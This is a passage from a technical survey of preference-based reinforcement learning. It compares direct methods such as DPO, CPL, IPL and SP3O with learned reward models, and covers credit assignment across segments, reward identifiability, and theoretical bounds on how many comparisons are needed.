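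The example also limits a claim Swamy and colleagues make for SPO, that if a reward explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the optimal policy for that reward. This is true if the judge compares what policies earn on average, or if each policy leads to a single outcome, but not if the judge compares single runs with random outcomes. The judge does that here, so the gambler is the minimax winner despite earning less on average. Adding Bradley-Terry noise doesn't fix this, because the judge would still prefer the gamble about 66 percent of the time.

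A reward model can easily make the same mistake, so this example doesn't favor reward models. If the model scores only the choice to gamble, the best fit to an error-free judge's 90 percent win rate is a reward of about 2.2 for gambling and 0 for playing safe. To do better, it has to score the gamble's two outcomes separately and learn that the loss is worse than −9, the value at which the gamble breaks even. As in the earlier gamble with a prize of 9 or 11, an error-free judge's comparisons of single outcomes can't show this. If the judge's errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons could show it, but only after many thousands of labels.

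Longer trajectories help both approaches. If each run repeats the gamble ten times, one loss outweighs nine wins, so a run that always gambles wins only 35 percent of its comparisons with a run that never gambles. The win rate then favours the safe policy, and the comparisons also give an additive reward model evidence about the size of the loss. The danger is therefore greatest for rare disasters that happen at most once in a run, and an agent trained on win rates can be expected to underrate them.

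### Short segments and importance weights

Whole trajectories can be tedious to judge, and many environments can't restart from a chosen state. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a direct method that compares short segments from anywhere in the agent's recent behaviour. For a fixed amount of footage, shorter segments also yield more labels.

A short segment may end before its consequences appear. SP3O deals with this by assuming that the judge takes the future into account. For segments of length $L$, the probability of preferring the first is

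$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\Big( \big[R(\sigma^1) + \gamma^{L-1} \hat Q(s_L^1, a_L^1)\big] - \big[R(\sigma^2) + \gamma^{L-1} \hat Q(s_L^2, a_L^2)\big] \Big)$$

$R$ is the discounted reward of the first $L-1$ steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\hat Q$ is the judge's estimate of what the agent will earn from the last step onward if it continues with the policy that produced the clip. The judge prefers a clip that ends with the key in hand to one that ends without it because the judge expects the agent to open the door. The regret model of Knox and colleagues ranks the clips the same way, but it assumes that the judge knows how the best policy would act, while SP3O's judge only has to guess how the current policy will continue. In both models, the judge does part of the critic's job by estimating future reward.

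SP3O queries the judge about the same pair of segments several times, takes the share of answers that favour the first segment, and converts that share into a difference in value by inverting the logistic function. For example, a share of 73 percent implies that the first segment is worth about 1 more than the second. If the judge always gives the same answer, the implied difference is infinite, so this step depends on the judge sometimes being inconsistent.

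Call the estimated difference for the $n$-th pair $D_n$. The segments come from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the method uses them to estimate how much better a new policy $\pi_\theta$ would do than the previous one, $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx \frac{1}{N_p} \sum_{n=1}^{N_p} D_n \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_{n,k} \mid s^1_{n,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_{n,k} \mid s^1_{n,k})} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_{n,k} \mid s^2_{n,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_{n,k} \mid s^2_{n,k})}$$

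$J$ is a policy's expected return and $N_p$ is the number of pairs. The ratios are importance weights, which count a segment more heavily if the policies under evaluation would produce it more often than the reference policy did. Increasing the right-hand side means raising the probability of the actions in segments with a positive $D_n$. At the first update, when all three policies are the same, the update weights every action in the first segment equally, by $D_n$. SP3O thus divides credit equally, as SPO does, but over a short segment, and relies on the many other segments to separate good actions from bad ones.

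The product of many ratios can vary widely. SP3O limits each ratio to a narrow range (0.8 to 1.2 in the experiments), but fifty ratios of 1.2 still multiply to about 9,100.

Assmus and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy is the current one, the gradient from segments equals the gradient from full trajectories up to a constant factor. That result assumes an accurate judge. They also bound the error in estimating a policy's value from segments when the judge's guess about the future may be off by as much as $\nu$. With probability $1 - \delta$, the error is at most

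$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1} \nu$$

where $N$ is the number of steps that the judge views per update. The first term grows with the segment length, because the same footage makes fewer segments. The second term shrinks, because a longer segment shows more of the actual rewards and leaves less to the judge's guess. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 steps to 50 roughly triples the first term and cuts the weight on the judge's error from 96 percent to 61 percent. A larger $N$ reduces only the first term, so the best length should increase with the labelling budget. In a test on a simulated running robot, it did.

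The experiments compare SP3O only with other methods that have no reward model: an online version of DPO, a related pairwise method called P3O, and ZPG, which compares the policy with randomly perturbed copies of itself. On three simulated robots, at least one of SP3O's three segment lengths did best at the longest time horizon. That supports using segments rather than full trajectories in long tasks, but it leaves open whether a reward model would have made better use of the same labels. The simulated judge also provided generous feedback, answering 50 times for each pair and estimating the future from the rewards that the agent actually went on to collect. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method needs extensive queries throughout training and so suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

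### Fitting a policy to a fixed set of labels

The methods so far gather new behaviour and new labels as they train. Offline methods work from a fixed dataset, and the best known is DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for language models and treats a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action.

They begin with the objective of two-stage RLHF, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For any reward $r$, the best policy has a known form:

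$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

It takes the reference probabilities, multiplies up those of high-reward responses, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains depends on the policy alone. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

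$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\, h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) \,] \big)$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest when the policy's log-ratios rank the two responses in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the ranking becomes correct.

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, adopt the regret model, which amounts to comparing sums of advantages under the best policy. They also reward the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices, with a weight $\alpha$. This makes the best policy a smooth function of the advantages:

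$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore take the place of the advantages in the preference formula. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected one $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \exp \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

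Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward model, critic or trial and error. In the three rooms, with $\alpha = 1$, no discounting and an automatic attempt at the door, the best policy takes the key 99.3 percent of the time and the apple 73 percent. The log-probabilities of taking and leaving the key differ by exactly 5, which is the regret for leaving it.

CPL doesn't need a critic because it assumes the labels already reflect long-run value. If the judge only adds up the rewards inside each clip, the label for a clip of room one is random, and a policy trained on such clips would take the key half the time.

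Comparing trajectories by advantage gives the same answer as comparing them by return when the judge sees complete trajectories from the same start and chance plays no part. The advantage of an action is then its reward plus the change it makes in the best value still achievable. When the advantages are summed over a complete trajectory, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the return minus the value of the starting state. That starting value is the same for both trajectories, so it doesn't affect the comparison. CPL can therefore be a fair competitor when a true reward produced the labels, provided the judge saw complete trajectories.

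Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited labels that follow the regret model. With fewer labels, it still learns a policy that is optimal for some reward, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That constraint also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave undetermined in a reward model. But many policies can still fit a small dataset equally well, including some that favour actions absent from it. CPL reduces this risk by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a factor below one, so the loss falls when the policy gives more probability to the recorded actions in both segments.

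Inverse preference learning (IPL) drops the reward network but keeps the critic and the usual assumption that judges add up rewards. It learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward-to-go after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward must then be whatever is left after subtracting the value of the next state $s'$:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Under the best policy with no discounting, an agent that holds the key and takes the apple can expect a total reward of 6, and the next room is worth 5, so the apple's reward is 1. An agent that takes the key can also expect 6, but the next room is worth 6, so the key's reward is 0. IPL puts these derived rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts $Q$ so that they fit the labels. It alternates this with updates that move $V$ towards the value of the best policy. It also penalizes large derived rewards, because the arbitrary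 constant in the rewards could otherwise let $Q$ keep growing.

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the labels under that penalty, as long as the underlying learning algorithm converges. Fitting an explicit reward model with the same penalty would lead to the same policy. IPL avoids the separate reward network and its settings, but the derived reward keeps changing while the policy trains, which sometimes made learning less stable.

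### The reward that remains

DPO, CPL and IPL use the comparisons directly, without training a separate reward model, but all three still assume that a reward or an advantage function explains the labels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward function as a log-ratio, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore fits a Bradley-Terry reward model whose parameters are those of a policy. CPL reduces to DPO when segments are one step long and start from the same state, and IPL also reduces to DPO in the single-step case.

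Swamy and colleagues give an example that this assumption excludes, in which judges prefer a to b 70 percent of the time, always prefer b to c, and always prefer c to a. No reward can represent these preferences, and they prove that DPO never finds the minimax winner, which mixes all three options. The example is no objection to DPO here, because a true reward can't produce such a cycle among single trajectories. But it does show that an experiment comparing DPO with a reward model compares two ways of representing a reward. Testing whether the agent needs a reward at all requires a method like SPO or Yu's per-step comparison. Even SPO needs a learned model if the labels come from a fixed dataset, because nobody can judge new trajectories. It uses a preference model, which takes two trajectories and predicts the winner, and which can make errors of its own.

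Another weakness of offline direct methods is that their loss depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to recorded behaviour. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The (A) orbits around the (B)". The only comparison in the data ranks Moon and Earth above Moon and Sun. One policy always puts Earth in the second blank. Another puts Earth after Moon but Sun after Earth. Both give the recorded sentences the same probability, so the loss can't separate them. Yet if a small error puts Earth in the first blank, the first policy writes that the Earth orbits around the Earth. A reward or preference model that encoded some astronomy could score that sentence without a new label, while DPO would probably need fresh comparisons of the policy's own output.

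## Whether comparisons of whole segments reveal the value of single steps

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on segment totals. Two sets of step rewards that give the same difference in totals for every compared pair therefore fit the labels equally well, so the data provide no basis for choosing the true one.

### Which steps the comparisons can separate

Go back to the three rooms and suppose that only two rewards are unknown, $k$ for taking the key and $d$ for opening the door. The current policy always tries the door, so every run with the key also includes the open door. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers a run with both to a run with neither 99.3 percent of the time, which means that the two totals differ by 5:

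$$k + d = 5$$

More labels of this kind make the estimate of $k + d$ more precise, but they never determine how that total divides between $k$ and $d$. The true rewards, $k = 0$ and $d = 5$, fit the labels perfectly, but so do $k = 2.5$ and $d = 2.5$, which gradient descent would reach if both started at zero. The values $k = 6$ and $d = -1$ also fit perfectly, and they would teach the agent to take the key and leave the door shut.

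The comparisons could also include a run in which the agent takes the key and walks past the door. If the judge compares it many times with a run that has neither the key nor the door, each wins half the time, so $k = 0$ and therefore $d = 5$. Only one new kind of comparison is needed, but it has to include behaviour that the old policy never produced. When labels are collected during training, an agent that wrongly learned to avoid the door would soon produce such runs itself, and the next labels would correct the mistake, which can't happen with a fixed dataset.

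How much would remain unknown if the judge compared everything? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answer this for a Bradley-Terry judge and unlimited labels. If the judge compares all possible segments, of every length and from every starting point, the labels determine the reward of every possible step. If the judge compares only complete trajectories from the start, they determine the rewards of reachable steps up to potential shaping, which replaces the reward $r$ with

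$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. The agent gains that much reward when it enters the state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a complete run, these gains and losses cancel except for the loss from leaving the starting state, which is the same for every run.

In the three rooms, let $\Phi$ be 5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, where the key counts as gone once the agent leaves room three. Taking the key now gives 5, opening the door gives 0, and walking past the door with the key gives −5. Every complete run has the same total as before, so no comparison of complete runs could detect the change. The change is also harmless, because shaping never changes which policies are optimal. By contrast, the rewards $k = 6$ and $d = -1$ leave walking past the door at 0, so they give the wrong total for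 a run that the judge never saw.

A reward model can therefore get the individual steps wrong and still lead to the right policy, as long as its totals are right for every run that the agent might try. How it divides each total among the steps still affects how fast the agent learns. With $\Phi = 5$, the agent is rewarded as soon as it takes the key. With $\Phi = -5$, taking the key gives a reward of $-5$ and opening the door gives 10. The totals are the same, but in the second case an agent that has not yet discovered the door would learn not to take the key.

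Cutting runs into very short segments makes it easier to see which step led to a preference, but it can hide the trade-offs between steps. Knox and colleagues prove that this can happen when the judge makes no errors. In a version with simple numbers, an agent can leave a room directly for a penalty of 10, or take a detour of two steps with equal penalties. The detour is better if each step's penalty is 4 and worse if it is 6. A judge who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so the better route can't be inferred from the labels. Comparing two-step segments would solve this task, but the proof shows how to build a similar one for any fixed segment length. As with the gamble on a prize of 9 or 11, Bradley-Terry noise would remove the problem in principle, but again only with many labels.

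### A constant that changes when to stop

Comparisons of equal-length segments also can't show whether a constant has been added to every step's reward, as in the example with 20 state-action pairs. The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it acts as a bonus or penalty for staying in the episode. An extra 0.1 per step adds 10 to an episode of 100 steps and 100 to an episode of 1,000 steps, so the longer episode gains an extra 90 unrelated to the task.

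Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward changes this to +1, so the best policy is to never reach the goal. Both reward functions predict the same preferences between segments of equal length. In their experiments on grid worlds with varying episode lengths, the standard reward model performed "catastrophically poorly" without a fix, whether the labels came from people or a program.

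The fix is to treat a finished episode as continuing in a final state where every step gives a known reward of zero. A three-step segment can then contain one real step and two of these empty ones. Adding a constant $c$ to the real rewards raises that segment's total by $c$ and an ordinary segment's total by $3c$, so the constant no longer cancels and can be inferred from the labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which tries to train people to judge the way the learning algorithm assumes, also added segment pairs that reduce this ambiguity. With these pairs, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset it tested.

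Many experiments, including those of Christiano and colleagues, avoid the problem of the free constant by making all episodes the same length. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the learned rewards would work in tasks where the agent has to decide when to stop. CPL doesn't have this problem because it leaves no such constant free.

### Trusting the step scores

PAWS, the method of Taranovic and colleagues, tests how much the ambiguity matters in practice. They first fit an advantage function $A_\phi$ to preferences between segments, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the sums. They then train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The weight can come from the whole segment or from the single step:

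$$w_{\text{segment}} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_t A_\phi(s_t, a_t)\Big), \qquad w_{\text{step}} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda} A_\phi(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates training on fewer, higher-scoring examples. PAWS uses the segment weight, so every action in a segment gets the same credit. SPO and SP3O also divide credit equally, but PAWS gets the score from a fitted model. The step weight relies on the model's score for a single step, which training never required to be accurate.

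The experiments covered ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. For each task, Taranovic and colleagues saved four policies at different stages of training and collected equal amounts of behaviour from each. On the door task, the four succeeded 2, 41, 83 and 100 percent of the time. They then used the best policy to label pairs of segments, marking as preferred the one whose actions that policy was more likely to take. Those probabilities reflect advantages, so the labels already accounted for long-run consequences, and the methods only had to split each judgment among the steps. Each method received 50 or 500 preferences and ran with ten random seeds.

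| Method | Success with 50 preferences (%) | Success with 500 preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (imitates all the data, ignores the labels) | 46 | 57 |
| CPL | 43 | 68 |
| CPL with an added KL term | 42 | 67 |
| IPL | 46 | 60 |
| P-IQL (fitted advantage, then offline reinforcement learning) | 49 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer (fitted reward, then offline reinforcement learning) | 50 | 74 |
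| Step weights, simple network | 40 | 67 |
| Step weights, Transformer | 44 | 63 |
| PAWS, simple network | 51 | 78 |
| PAWS, Transformer | 52 | 78 |

The last four rows give the most direct test, because they use the same kind of learned advantage function and only the weights differ. With 500 preferences, step weights lost 11 points with a simple network and 15 with a Transformer, a larger network that reads the segment as a sequence. The model ranked segments well enough to train a good policy, but its scores for single steps were much less useful.

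The table also supports fitting a model. With 50 preferences, the two established methods that fit a model scored slightly higher than behaviour cloning, which ignored the labels. Both versions of CPL scored lower than behaviour cloning, as did IPL, by half a point. The two established methods also beat the direct methods with 500 preferences. But step weights, which also use a fitted model, did worse than behaviour cloning with 50 preferences, so fitting a model was not enough by itself. The differences at 50 preferences are small compared with the uncertainty on a single task, which was often five to ten points either way.

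P-IQL and Preference Transformer also rely on step scores, yet they did better than the step weights. Both add a critic, which works with sums of scores over time. Summing may help smooth out errors in how the model divided the credit, though Taranovic and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In a separate experiment with 1,000 segments per task, the success of step weights fell sharply once segments contained more than one step, and most of the loss had occurred by a length of about 16. PAWS was much more stable. Christiano and colleagues had found instead that single-step clips gave worse results than longer ones, but they kept the number of labels fixed, while Taranovic and colleagues doubled it each time they halved the segment length, from 10,000 pairs at 64 steps to 20,000 at 32. Short segments are therefore better for locating credit when labels are unlimited, but worse when they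 are scarce.

They also trained one advantage function on segments of 64 steps and then changed only the segment length used for the weights. Success fell from 78 percent at 64 steps to 76 percent at 32, 70 percent at 16 and 64 percent at 8, which is almost as low as with single steps. This result is harder to attribute to other causes, because the labels and the model stayed the same throughout.

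A final PAWS experiment measured how well the trained policies agreed with the expert about which actions in a segment were good. For 1,000 segments per task, it ranked the actions by how likely the expert was to take them and by how likely the trained policy was. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.22 for segment weights and 0.05 for step weights. Even with segment weights the agreement was low, and on the lever-pulling task the correlation was −0.26. PAWS largely avoided relying on how credit is divided among steps, rather than solving that problem.

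All of this depends on each segment having come from a single policy, as Taranovic and colleagues point out. A segment's actions therefore tended to be all good or all bad, so giving each step equal credit loses little. The researchers expect step weights to do better when a segment mixes good and bad actions, as in datasets made by adding independent noise to an expert's actions. They argue that their data is more realistic, since an unskilled operator is unskilled throughout. That seems right for operating a robot arm, but a run through the three rooms can mix good and bad actions, because the agent can take the key and miss the apple.

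The ranking of the baselines was less clear with human judges. Ten people each compared 50 pairs on two of the tasks. On the door task, PAWS with the simple network succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for behaviour cloning and 56 percent for CPL. IPL succeeded 76 percent of the time, level with Preference Transformer and well ahead of P-IQL at 64 percent.

### When the judge has already assigned the credit

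If people judge segments by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, minimizing the loss recovers the optimal advantage (the advantage under the best policy) rather than a reward, because the optimal advantage is the function whose sums predict their preferences. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when a designer mistakes this function for the reward and trains an agent on it.

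| Action | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the key | 0 | −5 |
| Take the apple | 1 | 0 |
| Walk past the apple | 0 | −1 |
| Open the door with the key | 5 | 0 |
| Walk past the door with the key | 0 | −5 |

In theory, mistaking the optimal advantage for reward is harmless, and even helpful. The best action in every state scores 0, so the best possible total from any state is also 0, and an agent can behave optimally by picking the highest-scoring action each time. If it leaves the key, it learns immediately that this was a mistake. As with CPL, the judge's preferences already supply the estimates that a critic would otherwise have to learn. The optimal advantage is a shaped version of the true reward, with $\Phi$ equal to the best value still achievable from each state.

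Knox and colleagues tested this with labels that a program generated from regret. Across 100 small tasks, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 error-free labels than from the true reward. Regret can't explain why agents sometimes did better with the learned reward than with the true one in the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, because the program that labelled those clips only added up the rewards inside them.

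Small errors in the fitted function can make the best action in some states score slightly above or below 0, which causes problems for an agent that treats the scores as rewards. If the errors give a positive total to a loop (a path that returns to its starting state), the agent can go round it forever and collect an unlimited total. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the episode, even when it should keep going. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action in each state avoids both problems because it never adds up the scores.

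Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with 10 to 1,000 preferences. The agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the total of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. Padding finished episodes with empty steps again helped, by moving the best score in each state closer to 0. The mistake is therefore usually harmless in these tasks, and most dangerous when the agent must decide whether to stop. These frequencies may not hold in larger environments, since the grid worlds were tiny and the labels were perfectly regret-based.

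The regret view makes success with human labels harder to interpret in the dispute about reward models. A model fitted to such labels can score taking the key above leaving it without having learned any connection between the key and the door, because the person who judged the clips already knew the connection. CPL, a direct method, uses the same knowledge. Regret also leaves the problem of splitting a segment's score among its steps. In the PAWS experiments, the judge compared sums of advantages, and the fitted step scores were still unreliable.

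### Repairs to the step scores

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that a standard reward model scored most steps of a peg-unplugging task between 0.4 and 0.5. On a normalised scale, the true reward was below 0.05 for more than 40 percent of steps and much higher for a few. The paper attributes the mismatch to the loss, which compares only the segments' totals and has little effect once the preferred segment's total is far enough ahead. For example, a gap of 5 between two segments of 50 steps requires an average difference of only 0.1 per step. The loss is then already below 0.01, so further training does little to identify the one step that made the segment preferable.

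The proposed repair uses one expert demonstration. For each step in a labelled segment, the method searches the demonstration for the most similar state and action and measures the distance $d_t$. It turns the distances into weights that sum to one and puts the weighted total into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)}, \qquad R_\sigma = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

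Steps that resemble the expert's behaviour have more influence on the predicted preference, so a label changes their scores more. The constant $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become equal and the method becomes the standard reward model.

On eight Meta-World tasks, average success rose from 45 to 62 percent with 100 labels and from 42 to 69 percent with 200. With 100 labels, the largest gain was on the box-closing task, from 2 to 47 percent. Imitating the single demonstration without any preferences gave 18 percent on that task, so the improvement came from using the demonstration and the preferences together. The learned rewards within a segment also followed the true ones much more closely in the examples the paper plots.

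These gains are large, but the extra information about which steps mattered came from the demonstration, not the comparisons. The method also assumes that important steps look like the expert's, and that assumption would be a poor guide to which steps matter if the decisive step in a segment were a mistake.

Verma and Metcalf's 2024 repair, Hindsight PRIOR, adds a second loss. It divides the model's predicted total for a segment among the steps according to their estimated importance, then trains each step's score towards its share. The search-based paper tested this redistribution rule on three tasks, but with weights from a demonstration instead of Verma and Metcalf's own importance estimates. With 100 labels the results were almost the same as for the standard model. With 200 labels they were better on two tasks and worse on the third, and always well below the weighted sum. The paper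 suggests that the second loss conflicts with the preference loss.

A third option is to change the network. Preference Transformer processes the whole segment and learns an attention weight for each step. In the search-based experiments, its rewards varied more within a segment than the standard model's but still differed substantially from the true ones. With 100 labels it averaged 34 percent, 11 points below the simpler model. In the PAWS experiments, however, it was the strongest baseline. A larger network can represent a better division of credit, but it still learns only from segment labels, which don't identify the better division.

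### Good policies from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, judging the step scores by the policy they produce can be badly misleading. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline experiments, and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average, so the agent had no information about which steps were good.

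| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper robot, medium-quality data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| HalfCheetah robot, medium-quality data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah robot, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160 | 85 | 86 |

On the robot datasets in the table, a constant reward did about as well as the true one. This is partly because the learning algorithm behind these figures reduces to behaviour cloning when the reward is zero everywhere, and cloning works well if the data is good. In the maze, the recorded agent was travelling to random places, so imitating it did not lead to the goal. The reward mattered there, and a learned reward helped. In a smaller maze, where constant rewards gave about half the score of the true one, a model trained on 15 well-chosen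 comparisons came close to matching the true reward.

Even misleading rewards can produce policies that are better than the data, so imitation isn't the whole explanation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using zero rewards, random rewards and the true rewards with the sign reversed. On several datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, agents trained on these rewards often did much better than behaviour cloning, and occasionally better than agents trained on the true reward.

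Li and colleagues trace this to the combination of pessimism in offline algorithms and bias in the data. Pessimistic algorithms treat anything outside the data as bad, so the agent learns to remain in familiar situations for as long as possible. The data often contains few long failures. When the Hopper robot falls, the recording stops, so the longest recordings are also the most successful. An agent trained to stay within the data will therefore avoid falling, whatever reward it is given. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data has a helpful bias of this kind.

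The effect disappears without this bias. Recordings of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot that can't end an episode by falling, all last 1,000 steps, so they lack the bias. In most of those datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour or a clone of it. The true reward also mattered more in datasets that mix many policies, because an agent can stay within such data in many ways, only some of which are good.

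The search-based paper cites Shin and colleagues as its reason for preferring Meta-World to D4RL. Switching to Meta-World doesn't guarantee that results depend on the reward, since Li and colleagues also tested 15 Meta-World tasks and found that the two most pessimistic algorithms, trained on wrong rewards, usually matched or beat behaviour cloning. Their datasets differed from the search-based paper's, though, and a stronger reason to trust that paper's results is that every reward-learning method it compared used the same data and offline algorithm. One reward function gave 2 percent success on box-closing and another gave 47, so the reward must matter.

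A good final policy can come from correct step rewards, from wrong step rewards that add up to the right totals, or from data that would have produced it under almost any reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training on deliberately wrong rewards, to measure how much of the performance comes from the data alone. This control rules out the data as the explanation, but not wrong step rewards with the right totals. Experimenters can find out whether a model assigned credit correctly only by comparing its step scores with the true rewards, allowing for shaping, or by testing it on behaviour that separates steps which always occurred together in the training data.

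## How many comparisons each route needs in theory

A learned reward needs only the right totals, so the theoretical question is how many comparisons a learner needs to find those totals, or to learn without them. Several theorems address this question for a judge who follows a true reward. Most are upper bounds, which are numbers of comparisons or episodes (complete runs) that are enough for one particular algorithm. A smaller upper bound for one route doesn't show that the other is worse, because someone may find a better algorithm or a tighter proof for the other route.

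### Rewards on request

Wang and colleagues keep a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and replace only its source of rewards. Their preference-to-reward interface, P2R, starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one reference trajectory $\tau_0$ from a random policy. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface does the following:

1. It computes $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$ for every candidate $r$ still in the set.
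2. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns that difference without consulting the judge.
3. If they disagree, it has the judge compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, and returns that.
4. It then removes the candidates that fit the judge's answers badly.

The task with 20 state-action pairs, where comparisons can determine 19 of the rewards, shows why the queries run out. Once the judge has evaluated 19 suitably different trajectories, the return of any other trajectory can be calculated from those results, up to a constant, so the algorithm could run for another million episodes without making another query.

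For other kinds of reward function, the eluder dimension $d_R$ plays the part of the 19. It is roughly the largest number of times that a new trajectory can catch the candidates in disagreement. Each of these trajectories needs repeated comparisons to average out the judge's noise, which brings the total, leaving out constants and logarithms, to

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the final policy's return may fall short of the best, $g(\epsilon)$ is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preferences. The formula doesn't depend on the number of episodes, and the agent needs no more episodes than it would with the true reward.

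The number of comparisons can still be large. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, Wang and colleagues get $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that is $20{,}000/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $40{,}000/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons, and the factor $1/\alpha^2$ makes the second figure larger still. The interface reduces the number of labels needed when the environment is complicated and the reward is simple. These figures also assume that the judge compares single steps, so there is no credit to divide among steps. For whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues need a more elaborate algorithm, which keeps every model of the environment that fits the data, and the bound on comparisons grows with $d_R^3$.

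The theorem assumes that the reward class is realizable, meaning that the true reward is among the candidates. It also assumes that the learner knows the preference curve. Wang and colleagues show why with a judge who prefers A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 80 percent and A to C 90.3 percent. The logistic curve explains this with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and another curve explains it equally well with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the agent choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.61 and C otherwise. The gamble averages about −0.02 under the logistic rewards and +0.005 under the others, so the best choice depends on which curve is right. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, in which case B wins under both.)

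The slope $\alpha$ can matter more than anything else in the formula. If returns never differ by more than 1, a Bradley-Terry judge gives $1/\alpha^2 \approx 26$. In the three rooms, returns differ by up to 6 and $1/\alpha^2$ is about 164,000, because it is hard to estimate the size of a difference from near-certain preferences. The errors on repeated queries must also be independent. A program can meet this condition, but a person who sees the same pair twice will probably give the same answer.

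### One verdict for a whole run

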